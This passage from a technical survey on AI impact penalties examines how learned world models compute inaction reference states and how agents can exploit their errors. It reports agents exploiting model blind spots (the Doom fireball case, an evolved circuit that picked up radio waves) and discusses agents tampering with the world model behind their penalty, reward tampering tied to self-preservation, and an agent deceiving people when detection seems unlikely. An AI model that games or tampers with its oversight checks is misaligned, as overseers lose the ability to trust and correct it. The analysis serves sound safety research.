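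Inaction rollouts don't require this inference. They simulate the two branches into the future, so the designer only has to give both branches the same random draws.

### Why data on transitions do not settle the answer

The three steps assume that the designer knows $f$. Suppose the agent can either stand still or hum a tune, and the records show that visitors break the vase 10 per cent of the time in both cases. There are several causal models that fit these records perfectly:

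| How luck works | Expected deviation for humming |
|---|---|
| The same visitors are clumsy whether or not the agent hums | 0 |
| Humming gives each visitor a fresh chance of an accident | 0.18 |
| Humming saves every clumsy visitor and trips up an equal number of careful ones | 0.20 |

No amount of data would distinguish them, because nobody can observe the same visit both with and without the humming. The agent's penalty for humming therefore depends on an assumption that the transition data can't test.

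*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves this in general. In its simplest example, the outcome under one action is $U$, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the outcome under the other action is either $U$ or $1-U$. Both versions have the same distribution of outcomes under each action, but if the first action produced 0.9, the counterfactual outcome under the second is 0.9 in one version and 0.1 in the other. The paper shows that the smallest achievable worst-case error stays above zero even with complete knowledge of how likely every outcome is under every action.

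This result also applies to generative models. One way to get a counterfactual from such a model is to infer the random input that reproduces the observed outcome, then generate again with the same input and a different action. The answer depends on how the random inputs are labelled, and a designer could relabel them separately for each action without changing any probability the model assigns. The relabelled model would do equally well on every test against real transitions but give different counterfactuals.

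The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a world model as an internal simulator that enables both forward and counterfactual rollouts. In stochastic environments, however, a model trained on transitions can show what would probably follow from a different action, but not what would have followed on a particular occasion, unless the designer adds an assumption about how chance events carry over to the counterfactual case.

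Michael Oberst and David Sontag proposed one such assumption in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019). For each possible outcome $i$ with probability $p_i$, the model draws an independent random number $g_i$ from the Gumbel distribution. It then selects the outcome with the largest $\log p_i+g_i$, so each outcome occurs with probability exactly $p_i$. To find a counterfactual, the designer infers values of $g_i$ that fit the observed outcome, then keeps those values and replaces each $p_i$ with the outcome's probability under the other action. The outcome can change only to one whose probability, relative to that of the observed outcome, is higher under the other action.

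Humming doesn't change the probabilities, so it doesn't change the outcome either, and the deviation is 0. Suppose instead that the agent pushes the vase towards the edge of the table, which doubles the chance of breakage to 20 per cent. A vase that survives the push also survives in the reference, and a vase that breaks has an even chance of being whole in the reference, so the expected deviation is 0.10, compared with 0.26 for a fresh draw.

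This seems a reasonable default for an impact penalty, but it can be wrong. If the agent moves the vase from the hall to the kitchen, where a different but equally clumsy visitor passes by, the vase still has a 10 per cent chance of breaking. The Gumbel-max model gives a deviation of 0, but the two visitors' accidents are independent, so the true deviation is 0.18.

### Adding the observed surprise to a second prediction

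Two papers from 2026 build models that predict same-luck outcomes. *Counterfactual World Models* measures how accurate the predictions are and how well they support planning, while *Look Back* measures how well agents learn a task. Neither paper tests impact penalties, but both provide evidence on whether the reference state can be computed.

*Counterfactual World Models* starts from a boat that a hidden current pushes off course. An ordinary model can predict only where the boat ends up on average over all the currents it might meet. After the voyage, the gap between the prediction and the boat's real position shows what this current did. The method adds that gap to the prediction for a different heading. Let $y$ be the outcome after the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, and let $m(s,a)$ be the model's average prediction for that action. The estimate for another action $b$ is

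$$\hat y(b)=y+m(s,b)-m(s,a).$$

The models in the paper are *joint-embedding predictors*. They predict the numerical features that a pretrained image network would extract from the next image, rather than generating the image itself. The method requires two predictions and one addition, with no extra training.

Let $\Delta$ be the true effect of switching actions on this occasion. The method adds the average of $\Delta$ instead of $\Delta$ itself, so its mean squared error is the variance of $\Delta$ across disturbances. If the disturbance is additive, as when the current moves the boat by the same amount whatever the heading, the variance is zero and the answer is exact. The paper proves that no other rule is exact in every additive world.

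Many physical systems are close to additive over short times. If the action and the disturbance act as separate forces for a duration $h$, each changes the state in proportion to $h$. They affect each other only through the changes they have already made, so their interaction adds a term of at most $Ch^2$, for some constant $C$. Subtracting one outcome from the other then leaves an error of at most $2Ch^2$. The paper also proves that, for small $h$, no other method with the same information has a meaningfully smaller worst-case error.

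The tests used simulated robots and vehicles with hidden faults, such as an offset in a motor's target position. The score is the share of variation in the true counterfactual outcomes that the predictions explained. On four simulators, including a robot hand and a ball-in-cup game, the method explained 86 to 96 per cent, compared with 38 to 46 per cent for the same models without the observed outcome. A predictor with a perfect model of the simulator but without the observed outcome explained only about 50 per cent, so on these tasks observing the outcome improved predictions more than having a perfect model did. For an underwater vehicle, the method needed 16 times as much data to reach 90 to 94 per cent.

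The method's failures matter more for vases, because a vase going over an edge is an abrupt event, like a robot touching a block. In a task where the robot may or may not touch the block, the method explained between −44 and 6 per cent of the variation in the block's velocity, even with exact average predictions. Ignoring the observed outcome explained 20 to 39 per cent. The method also failed on faults that scale the command, such as a worn motor that delivers only part of it, and on raw pixels, where adding the difference between two average images left a dark imprint and a blurred copy of the boat.

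If the agent blocks the visitor and the vase survives, the formula gives $1+0.9-1$, or 0.9 of a vase. That is correct as an average, but the room could never be in that state, and a measure such as reachability has no sensible value for it.

Using the formula for an impact penalty has another consequence. With the no-op as the alternative action, the difference between the real state and the reference is

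$$y-\hat y(\varnothing)=m(s,a)-m(s,\varnothing).$$

The observed outcome no longer appears in this difference. A deviation measure that depends only on the difference is therefore equivalent to comparing two simulations, so it misses any harm that the model fails to predict. The observation affects the result only if the measure also depends on where the two states are, as reachability does.

The method also needs training data in which the choice of action didn't depend on anything hidden from the model. Suppose a robot's safety system stops it whenever someone comes near, and the model doesn't see the person. In the data, the robot will often be standing still when people knock over vases. The model would learn to predict broken vases when the robot does nothing, so an agent that broke one would receive too small a penalty.

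*Counterfactual World Models* applies the correction to one transition at a time, which is enough for a stepwise reference without rollouts, but leaves chains of counterfactuals over several transitions to future work. Its planning tests suggest why each step needs its own observation. When one fault lasted for a whole episode, reusing the observed error raised success over three steps from 4–25 per cent to 11–51 per cent. When a new fault occurred at random at every step, reusing the error changed success by between −4 and 6 percentage points.

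### Keeping the obstacles where they were

*Look Back* handles noise more generally, because the noise inversion described earlier doesn't require the effects of the action and the luck to be additive. Its diffusion model still can't learn from transitions alone which causal model is true. But the agent uses the counterfactual returns as a baseline for judging its real return, and the paper proves that any causal model consistent with the transition probabilities leaves the agent's learning signal correct on average. The choice of causal model affects only how noisy the signal is.

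An impact penalty doesn't have this protection, because the reward itself depends on the reference state. The causal models for humming would all work equally well as unbiased yardsticks, but they give expected penalties of 0, 0.18 and 0.20.

The paper also trains models on pairs of outcomes that share the same noise, and proves that this can be easier than ordinary prediction. An ordinary model has to learn how often each kind of visitor comes, whereas a counterfactual model is shown which visitor came and has to learn only what the action changes. With $N$ pairs and a finite set $\Omega$ of candidate models that includes the true one, the expected error (a squared distance between distributions, at most 1) is no more than

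$$\frac{1+\ln|\Omega|}{N}.$$

For 1,000 candidates and 1,000 pairs, this is about 0.008. At the first step of an episode, with at least 269 pairs and at least 269 possible values of the visible noise, the guarantee is better than the worst case for any ordinary model trained on the same number of transitions. A crowded room could easily have that many possible noise values. But the pairs have to come from a simulator that can replay the same luck, the limitation that worried Krakovna and colleagues.

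In one experiment, several agents each made a choice, and all received a reward that depended on everyone's choices. As the number of agents grew, the counterfactual models remained easier to learn than ordinary ones, because they could infer the others' contribution from the observed result. But the others chose without seeing what the agent did, whereas people in a room react to a robot. A designer therefore can't treat their behaviour as luck that carries over unchanged into the counterfactual future.

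The diffusion model was tested without paired data on the dinosaur game in the Chrome browser, where the player jumps over or ducks under obstacles that appear at random. The player's action doesn't affect the obstacles, so they should stay the same when the model changes the action. With noise inversion, the average pixel error in the obstacles was 2.34, compared with 9.57 for ordinary prediction from the same kind of model. Noise inversion would therefore remove most of the spurious impact that redrawn obstacles add to a penalty that compares images directly.

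Another check kept the action the same, so the prediction should have matched the observation. The error was 0.37 with inversion and 1.89 without it. The case of an idle agent is similar, because its reference state should match reality exactly. The nonzero error suggests that a small spurious penalty would remain.

Agents that learned from counterfactual predictions hit 3.8 per cent of obstacles, compared with 7.9 per cent for agents that learned from ordinary predictions. The ordinary-prediction agents' rate varied by about 14 points across 15 training runs, so a few failed runs may explain much of the gap.

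The theory in *Look Back* assumes that the noise at each step is independent of the noise at every other step. It does not cover hidden variables that persist over time, which the paper leaves to future work. But the chance factors that affect a visitor often persist. Someone who is tired or in a hurry stays that way for the whole visit, and the agent may see signs of it long before the vase is in danger.

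## Agents that exploit the model, and models that change

The errors described so far were accidents, but an agent that compares predicted penalties before it acts tends to choose the actions whose harm the model underestimates.

### Why the lowest estimate is often wrong

Suppose a robot can cross a room by five routes, and each earns $r=3$ points. The model estimates each route's impact as $\hat d$, and the robot scores the route as $r-\beta\hat d$, with $\beta=10$. Each estimate is the true impact plus an error. A low estimate may mean that the route has little impact or that the model has missed something, and the robot can't tell which.

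| Route | True impact | Error | Estimate | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | +0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | +0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | +0.2 | 0.4 | −1 |
| D | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | −1 |
| E | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 2 |

The robot takes route E, the most harmful of the five. With a correct model it would have taken route A. The errors add up to zero, so a designer who checked only the average estimate would find nothing wrong. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports a similar problem in language-model agents that use a world model to foresee risks. The world model can be accurate overall but still cover the risky cases poorly.

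Neither the true impact nor the estimate can fall below zero, so a model can underestimate a destructive route by a lot but can't underestimate a harmless one. The errors therefore depend on the harm, and if they didn't, the route with the lowest estimate would still be less harmful than average and the penalty would only be weaker than intended.

The problem grows with the number of plans the agent compares. Suppose every plan has a true impact of 0.5, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the lowest estimate is 0.38 among 5 plans, 0.25 among 100, and 0.11 among 10,000. An agent that compares more plans therefore expects a smaller penalty for the same impact.

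If an agent learns by trial and error and its penalty is based on the observed room, it can't gain from damage that the model failed to predict. It can still exploit errors in the reference state, because training reinforces any route past vases that the model wrongly predicts will fall on their own. With the stepwise reference, the agent also chooses the states from which the model makes its predictions, so it can learn to enter states where the model predicts too much damage.

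### Exploitation in learned models

Researchers call this *model exploitation*. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) describes a well-known case from 2018, when David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned model of the video game Doom. In some runs, the agent moved in a way that kept the simulated monsters from shooting any fireballs. When a fireball began to form, the agent extinguished it by moving, which isn't possible in the real game. The agent had access to the model's internal states, which made the model's weaknesses easier to find.

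The problem persists in much larger models. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (*WoVR*, 2026) trained robot policies inside a video model with about five billion parameters. The success rate in the simulated world could keep rising while the rate in the test environment lagged behind. The gap narrowed after the researchers retrained the video model on data from the improved policy.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines whether a designer can rule this out. It calls a model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. The paper proves that a model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the real environment does. The proof assumes that the agent can vary its action probabilities continuously and that neither the model nor the environment gives every policy the same value. The result still holds if the designer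 considers only near-optimal policies.

The result doesn't show that an agent would find such a pair, or that the reversal would matter much. The paper therefore also asks when every reversal stays below a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Let $\delta$ be the largest gap between the model's probability for any set of next states and the true probability, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Reversals larger than $\varepsilon$ are impossible if the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is at most

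$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

If $\delta=0.01$ and the tolerance is 1, which is the most the agent can earn in one step, the safe horizon is 11 steps. At $\gamma=0.99$, the effective horizon is 100 steps and $\delta$ would have to be about 0.0001. This theorem applies to an impact penalty if the designer treats the simulated inaction world as part of the state, so that errors in predicting inaction also count towards $\delta$.

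Some agents show little sign of exploitation. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task in which the agent swings up a jointed pendulum. The paper suggests that this is probably because the agent predicts only a short way ahead and replans at every step. Either protection would be hard to use for an impact penalty, because short rollouts miss delayed side effects and new observations can't correct the predicted future in which the agent does nothing.

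### Effects the model can't follow

Another objection is that an agent could act through effects that are too hard to model. Suppose a robot gets more reward when the hall is empty, so it turns up the heating until everyone leaves. A model that predicts temperatures but not people's reactions would predict only the rise in temperature. More generally, an agent could make a small, permitted change that sets off a long chain of events, and be penalized only for the part that the model can predict.

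An agent that plans with the same model can't do this on purpose, because it can't aim at an effect that its model doesn't predict. The objection applies when the agent has learned something that the model hasn't, which can happen through trial and error alone. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that would produce a steady 25 kHz signal without the capacitors that such a circuit usually needs. One circuit scored almost perfectly but generated no stable signal of its own. It used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio waves from nearby computers. The algorithm found this circuit without a model of radio waves, because circuits that happened to pick them up scored higher.

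Every action has unpredictable effects, so counting them all as impact wouldn't help. Naiff and Goel point out that lifting a finger can alter the weather, which can delay a conception by seconds and so change who is born. They want an impact measure to cover only somewhat predictable effects. Exempting the rest does no harm if the penalty's model can predict everything the agent can. Otherwise, the agent can deliberately cause effects that it can predict but the model can't, and avoid the penalty for them.

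### When a better model changes what counts as impact

In their 2023 review, Naiff and Goel raise two more concerns about world models and say the literature on both was lacking. One is that a model changes as it learns, and the meaning of "low impact" may change with it. They compare this to a person who once thought private blasphemy was a grave act but, after losing their faith, thinks it has no consequences.

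This can happen with relative reachability even when the new model is more accurate. In the four-state room, breaking the vase gave a deviation of one half. Suppose a new model also records ten yes-or-no facts that the robot can't change, such as whether the building has a cellar. The number of states rises from 4 to 4,096. The robot can still reach only four of them while the vase is whole and two once it has broken, so the deviation falls to $2/4{,}096$. With $\beta=10$, the penalty for breaking the vase drops from 5 points to about 0.005.

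Averaging only over the states reachable from the reference would fix this case. It wouldn't help if the new model divided the world differently, for instance by representing a vase and its shards as the same amount of pottery.

Naiff and Goel suggest teaching the agent about impact last, once it has a world model, by having people rate the impact of its actions. The designer could train a separate impact classifier on these ratings and leave the world model untouched. This protects the agent's concept of impact until the next world model update. Naiff and Goel also warn that the agent may learn to manipulate the classifier.

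This concern still seems to have received little direct study. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) includes prediction updates in what a safety analysis should cover, but it stresses the danger that an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable. The vase's penalty shrank because the model became more detailed, without any inaccurate prediction. A designer could at least keep a fixed set of recorded accidents and check after each update that their penalties haven't changed.

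### When the agent changes the model

Naiff and Goel also worry that an agent may gain by altering its own model. Suppose the agent has broken a vase and loses 1 point per step for the remaining 80 steps. If it can make the model predict that the vase would have broken anyway, it avoids losing those 80 points without repairing the vase.

More has been written about the related problem of *reward tampering*, where an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that tampering is the rational choice for a sufficiently capable reward maximiser, and that even the prospect of it would give the agent a reason to preserve itself. Naiff and Goel think the incentive to tamper with a world model is even stronger. Tampering with the reward only produces a better signal, but an agent that tampers with its world model so that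 it no longer expects a penalty can also pursue its goals in the real world by high-impact means.

An agent also has a reason not to corrupt the model it plans with, since it would then plan badly. It would do better to corrupt only the predictions of what happens if it does nothing, which is easier if a separate model makes them.

Whether an agent gains from tampering with its model depends on how it judges its plans. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter concluded in 2016 that self-modification is harmless exactly when an agent evaluates futures with its current utility function. The same reasoning should apply to a world model. Suppose an agent considers editing its model and then breaking the vase. If it judges this plan with its present model, the reference still contains a whole vase, so the agent gains nothing from the edit. An agent that maximises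 the penalised reward it will actually receive does gain. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains agents on the reward they receive, so it doesn't protect against this tampering.

An agent can also shift the model without planning to. If the designer keeps retraining the model on the agent's experience, a clumsy robot will produce training data with many broken vases. The data will include few cases where the robot stands still, so the retrained model may predict that vases break even when the robot does nothing, which would lower the penalty for breaking them.

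### Charging for uncertainty

The usual defence against exploitation is to make the agent pay for uncertainty. The designer trains an *ensemble*, several copies of the model that start from different random weights. The copies tend to agree where they have plenty of data and disagree elsewhere. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form as

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),$$

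where $u$ measures the disagreement and $\lambda$ sets how much it costs. A method called MOPO works this way. Another, MOReL, is stricter: as *UNIQ* (2026) describes it, the method marks off a "halt" region of unfamiliar states and imposes an enormous penalty on entering it.

In the example with five routes, suppose the copies disagree by 0.1 about route A, by 0.2 about routes B, C and D, and by 0.5 about route E. If the designer adds the disagreement to the estimated impact, route E rises to 0.6 and route A becomes the lowest, at 0.4. The robot no longer takes route E, the most harmful route, whose impact the model had underestimated. But the penalty for route A is now 4 points, more than the 3 it earns, so the robot stays where it is. With a correct model, the penalty would have been 1 point, and route A would have been worth taking.

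Lowering $\beta$ can get the agent moving again. Naiff and Goel describe starting with a penalty weight so high that the agent does nothing, then reducing it until the agent completes the task. They warn that a safe and effective setting may not exist or may be unstable. Because of model exploitation, the first plan to become worthwhile as $\beta$ falls may be the one whose harm is most underestimated. Without the charge for uncertainty, the robot starts taking route E once $\beta$ falls below 30, whereas route A becomes worthwhile only at 10. With the charge, the robot starts with route A, at 7.5.

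Robot experiments show a similar trade-off. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) trained a walking policy for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 or less, the policy exploited the model's errors, and with $\lambda$ at 2.0 or more, it became overly cautious. A value of 1.0 gave the best balance.

The right strength also varies between tasks. In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to score how unreliable each simulated video clip was, and reduced the reward accordingly. A moderate reduction worked best in two groups of tasks, but a third group needed a reduction more than three times as strong. They could find these settings by measuring how often the robot succeeded. The designer of an impact penalty has no similar way to measure missed impact, because the penalty failed to register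 that harm.

Disagreement within an ensemble also can't reveal an error that all its members share. If no member's training data included a visitor, they all predict an empty room. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that predicted uncertainty may not match the true dynamics outside the training data.

That paper measures uncertainty by the largest standard deviation that any member predicts, which includes ordinary chance as well as uncertainty about the model. Suppose every member correctly predicts that a visitor will break the vase 10 per cent of the time. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.1\times0.9}=0.3$ if the agent lets the visitor pass and 0 if it blocks them. The penalty therefore gives the agent a reason to block the visitor, even though the model is perfect. To avoid this, the designer has to penalise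 only disagreement between the members' probabilities.

*Epistemic Traps* (2026) proposes building the pessimism into the beliefs an agent can hold. In its example, an agent deceives people if it thinks the chance of getting caught is below some critical value. The agent is safe if every belief it can hold lies above that value, whatever the true chance is. For a shortcut that saves 2 points but risks breaking a vase worth 10 points, the critical probability of breakage is 0.2. An agent that can only believe the risk is above 0.2 never takes the shortcut, even when the real risk is one in a thousand, and no amount of evidence can change its mind.

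More caution doesn't always make an agent safer. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that more conservative offline training increased reward hacking when reasoning models later adapted online.

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) repairs the model's weak spots instead of steering the agent away from them. Judges choose which of two simulated clips looks more physically realistic, and the clips come from the regions where an ensemble's predictions differ most. In a ten-by-ten maze, 1,600 such comparisons raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6 to 97.2 per cent. The method is designed for human judges, but the paper tests its feasibility with a program that knows the true dynamics. People could probably spot a vase that vanishes from an idle room, but they would find it harder to say whether a particular visitor would have come.

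### Separating and freezing the model

A designer can also train the model separately from the agent and prevent the agent from accessing it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops a version of this idea. Its predictor can forecast the consequences of actions, but training never rewards it for the effects of its own forecasts on the world. The paper argues that such a predictor has no incentive to steer events towards its predictions.

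This removes one source of manipulation, but the agent that receives the penalty is still under pressure to find the predictor's mistakes. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) notes that an agent has an incentive to exploit a world model's blind spots whenever the model supplies the agent's reward or checks its work. The agent may also know more than a separate model captures, which could let it route effects through consequences that the model can't predict. The agent can still influence the model's inputs, for example by standing in front of a camera.

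A stronger measure is to freeze the model at deployment, which keeps its concepts fixed and prevents the agent from influencing it through new training data. But this also preserves the model's errors, so an agent that keeps learning has unlimited time to find them.

Tests by Jiang and colleagues suggest that freezing the model limits the agent's performance, because a frozen model is never trained on the agent's later behaviour. With a model trained on 1,500 recordings of the original policy, the robot succeeded in 75.8 per cent of trials, averaged over two groups of tasks. Adding 1,000 more recordings of the same policy raised this to 77.5 per cent, while adding 1,000 from the improved policy instead raised it to 82.5 per cent. Occasional updates under human supervision would be a compromise, though each one could again change what counts as impact.

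### When overestimating impact is not the safer mistake

Most of these remedies make the agent more cautious, which fits Naiff and Goel's view that overestimating impact is the safer mistake. A real accident cited by Bhamidipaty and colleagues supports this caution. A robotaxi failed to model a pedestrian trapped beneath it and drove on, dragging the person. The car might have stopped if its model had overestimated the harm of driving on.

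The argument relies on the assumption that stopping is safe. Suppose a care robot is helping someone to stand up and gets a reward of 20 points for finishing. The ensemble's predictions of how the person will move vary, so the robot receives a penalty of 5 points for each of the five remaining steps. Letting go is the no-op. If the penalty compares two simulated futures, they are identical when the robot does nothing, so letting go incurs no penalty even though the person falls. Finishing brings a total penalty of 25 points and a reward of only 20, so the robot lets go.

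Raising the estimates for every other action makes this worse, because the penalty for inaction stays at zero. Naiff and Goel mention a case like the car on the winding road when they discuss reference states. It also limits their later argument that overestimating impact is the safer mistake, which holds only if the default policy is itself safe, such as continuing to hold the person or bringing the car to a controlled stop. The designer then has to know in advance what a safe default would be in every state where the agent might fall back on it.

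## Learned shortcuts that avoid simulating the reference state

Most deviation measures use only a few facts about the reference state. Attainable utility, for example, depends only on how much of each auxiliary reward the agent could still collect from that state. If the agent can learn those amounts from experience, it doesn't have to predict the reference state.

### Learning the value of doing nothing

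Reinforcement learning already has a quantity that fits. The *action value* $Q_i(s,a)$ is the largest discounted total of auxiliary reward $i$ that the agent can collect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts as well as possible. *Attainable utility preservation* compares the value of the agent's action with the value of the no-op, $\varnothing$. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, give their agent the reward

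$$R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal R|}\sum_{i}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|,$$

where $\lambda$ does the job of $\beta$.

This is the stepwise comparison in another form. Let $s^a$ be the state that action $a$ leads to and $s^\varnothing$ the state that the no-op leads to. If the auxiliary reward depends only on the current state, it cancels, which leaves

$$Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)=\gamma\big(\mathbb E[V_i(s^a)]-\mathbb E[V_i(s^\varnothing)]\big).$$

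In a deterministic environment, the penalty is therefore $\gamma$ times the attainable utility deviation from the stepwise inaction reference.

The agent learns these values from its ordinary moves. After each move from $s$ to $s'$, it shifts its estimate of $Q_i(s,a)$ towards $R_i(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_i(s',a')$. One move can update the values for every auxiliary reward, because only the reward term $R_i$ differs between them. Once the agent has learned the values, it can compute the penalty without predicting states or running rollouts. With one auxiliary reward, the penalty for a step takes two look-ups.

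The method also handles chance events better than a fresh simulated draw. Suppose an auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step on which a vase is whole, with $\gamma=0.9$, so a whole vase has a value of 10 and a broken one 0. If the agent does nothing, a visitor will break the vase 10 per cent of the time, so the no-op future has an average value of 9. The agent receives no penalty for doing nothing, a penalty of $0.9\times(10-9)=0.9$ for blocking the visitor, and a penalty of $0.9\times 9=8.1$ for smashing the vase. It therefore has no incentive to interfere, whereas a fresh draw would have given it one.

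### What the agent can no longer measure

An agent can learn $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ because it has been in state $s$ or similar states. To use the initial inaction reference, it would have to simulate the state the world would be in after hundreds of steps without it. The shortcut therefore works only for the stepwise comparison and, like that comparison, misses delayed effects that the agent could still reverse.

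In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) tests this approach in small gridworlds. An agent that learned all its values by trial and error, without a model, behaved well in four of five tests. It kept a crate out of a corner, avoided a pacing human, did not put a rescued vase back on its conveyor belt, and let a pallet pass. It failed only the off-switch test, which it could not pass without rollouts.

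Raising the penalty didn't help because an agent with $\lambda$ above 1 never goes to the goal. In these tests, Turner divided the penalty by the total auxiliary value of the no-op. Reaching the goal ends the episode and brings every auxiliary value to zero, so the penalty for finishing is exactly $\lambda$, while the reward is 1.

An agent could in principle also learn the rollout values from observed no-ops, but it would need data on long periods of inaction, which agents seldom collect. The SafeLife experiments didn't use any rollout values.

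The error that was in the predicted state is now in $Q$. If the agent never broke a vase while learning the values, it has no evidence of how a broken vase affects them. As with any comparison of two predictions, the agent also receives no penalty for harm that the learned values fail to anticipate.

The values have to be accurate, because the differences that matter can be small. Turner and colleagues prove that if the agent can get from either of two states to the other within $k$ steps, no auxiliary reward between 0 and 1 can make their values differ by more than

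$$\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}.$$

At their discount factor of 0.97, the limit is 1 for $k=1$ and 4.7 for $k=5$, while the penalty for an irreversible change can reach 33. An agent that moves a crate and can easily put it back therefore gets only a small penalty, which is desirable. But an error of 3 per cent of the largest possible value is also about 1, as large as the maximum penalty for a move that the agent can undo in one step. Only errors that $Q_i(s,a)$ and $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ share cancel out. Turner and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn the difference directly instead of subtracting one large number from another.

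The method also needs a no-op. The paper names environments without one as an open problem, along with effects far from the agent, which may not change the agent's auxiliary values.

### One meaningless reward in SafeLife

The gridworld agents had auxiliary rewards that assigned a random number to every state. SafeLife has far too many states for an agent to learn the value of such a reward, so Turner and colleagues used an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses each view of the board and then tries to rebuild the view from the compressed version. Theirs compressed the view to a single number, which they used as the only auxiliary reward, although they had not chosen it to measure side effects.

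Training took five million steps on most tasks:

1. For 100,000 steps, the agent moved at random to collect views for the autoencoder.
2. For 1 million steps, it learned action values for the autoencoder's number.
3. For 3.9 million steps, it trained on the penalised reward. The action values stayed fixed, and $\lambda$ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

Raising $\lambda$ gradually lets the agent learn the task first. If the penalty for side effects is too large early in training, the agent settles on doing nothing.

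The comparison agent trained with the same learning algorithm for the same number of steps, but without a penalty. On the task with more fragile patterns, both agents trained for an extra million steps.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy levels | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
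| Build patterns, more fragile patterns nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, with random spawners | 39% | 111% |

Turner and colleagues scored side effects by running each level forward without the agent and comparing the fragile green cells at the end. This gives an exact initial inaction reference, which the agent never used in training. The results show that a stepwise penalty that is easy to compute can reduce impact as measured against a reference that is hard to compute. Outside a simulator, a designer could train an agent the same way but couldn't check the result against the exact reference.

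Three of the four tasks are weak tests of inaction references because their levels don't change by themselves, so recording the starting state would have been enough. Another agent in the study, which was penalized for every cell that differed from the start, caused fewer side effects on two of those tasks, although it earned less reward. On the task with spawners, where the board keeps changing, that agent wandered about and usually earned no reward. The learned values did well on this task, which is the real test of the shortcut.

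The size of the effect is less certain. In a separate set of runs on the easy levels, the penalised agent with the same default settings caused just over half as many side effects as the unpenalised agent, compared with 27.8 per cent as many in the main experiment. Results depended on which randomly generated levels the agent trained on. The main experiment also tested each agent on the same eight levels it had trained on, and side effects tended to increase when training covered more levels. Even so, for every number of training levels tried, the worst version of the penalised agent caused fewer side effects than the unpenalised one.

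Surprisingly, one arbitrary auxiliary reward is enough. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern lowers the attainable value of most rewards, so almost any reward will reflect the loss. They could not explain why four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than one, even though adding more had helped in gridworlds. They also suspect that the penalty made the task easier to learn, since the agent improved faster after the penalty began. If so, some of the gain in reward may have little to do with impact.

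The penalty's strength still needed tuning. With a final $\lambda$ of 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher settings it stopped moving. The penalty added a modest amount of computation, with each trial taking 8 GPU-hours compared with 6 for the unpenalised agent.

Turner proposes a way to get better auxiliary values without extra training. A factory could first train an agent to handle vases, then to clean and then to make widgets. When the agent gets a more ambitious job, the designer reuses the values from those three tasks to penalize it for breaking vases, making messes or damaging the machines. This would tie the penalty to things people care about, but only for the tasks the designer thought of.

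### Remembering what the no-op did

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues kept the initial inaction reference but stepped it forward using remembered outcomes of the no-op, assuming no change where the agent had never tried it. This worked about as well as an exact model, but four of their five levels contain nothing that moves by itself. In a level with only a vase, boxes or coins, the assumption of no change is correct even where the agent has never tried the no-op. Only the sushi level, which has a moving belt, could have exposed a bad approximation.

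The results for their learned value network show the same pattern. One part encodes the agent's state, another encodes the goal, and the network combines the two codes into a single value. The agent trains the network on goals drawn from 100 states it has encountered. The table below gives the average number of unwanted events per episode, counting interference on the sushi level and side effects on the others.

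| Level | No auxiliary reward | Learned values, no reference | Learned values, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Vase | 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| One box | 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Two boxes | 2 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Three boxes | 3 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

The choice of reference state made a large difference on the sushi level and none on the static levels. On the three-box level, the learned values prevented only about two thirds of the side effects, so the network's errors mattered more there than the choice of reference.

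The no-change assumption is much riskier in a larger world. A room with 20 objects, each in one of two places, has about a million possible arrangements. An agent that trains for 50,000 episodes of 20 steps takes a million steps. If it does nothing on a fifth of them, and never twice in the same arrangement, it tries the no-op in 19 per cent of the arrangements. If the untried arrangements are spread evenly, each new arrangement in the simulated run has an 81 per cent chance of freezing the run, which brings back the incentive to interfere.

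A neural network could fill the gaps by generalising from the no-ops the agent has tried. It would then be a learned world model limited to the no-op, and its errors would build up over the simulated run as they do in any other learned world model.

### Imagined rewards and real moves

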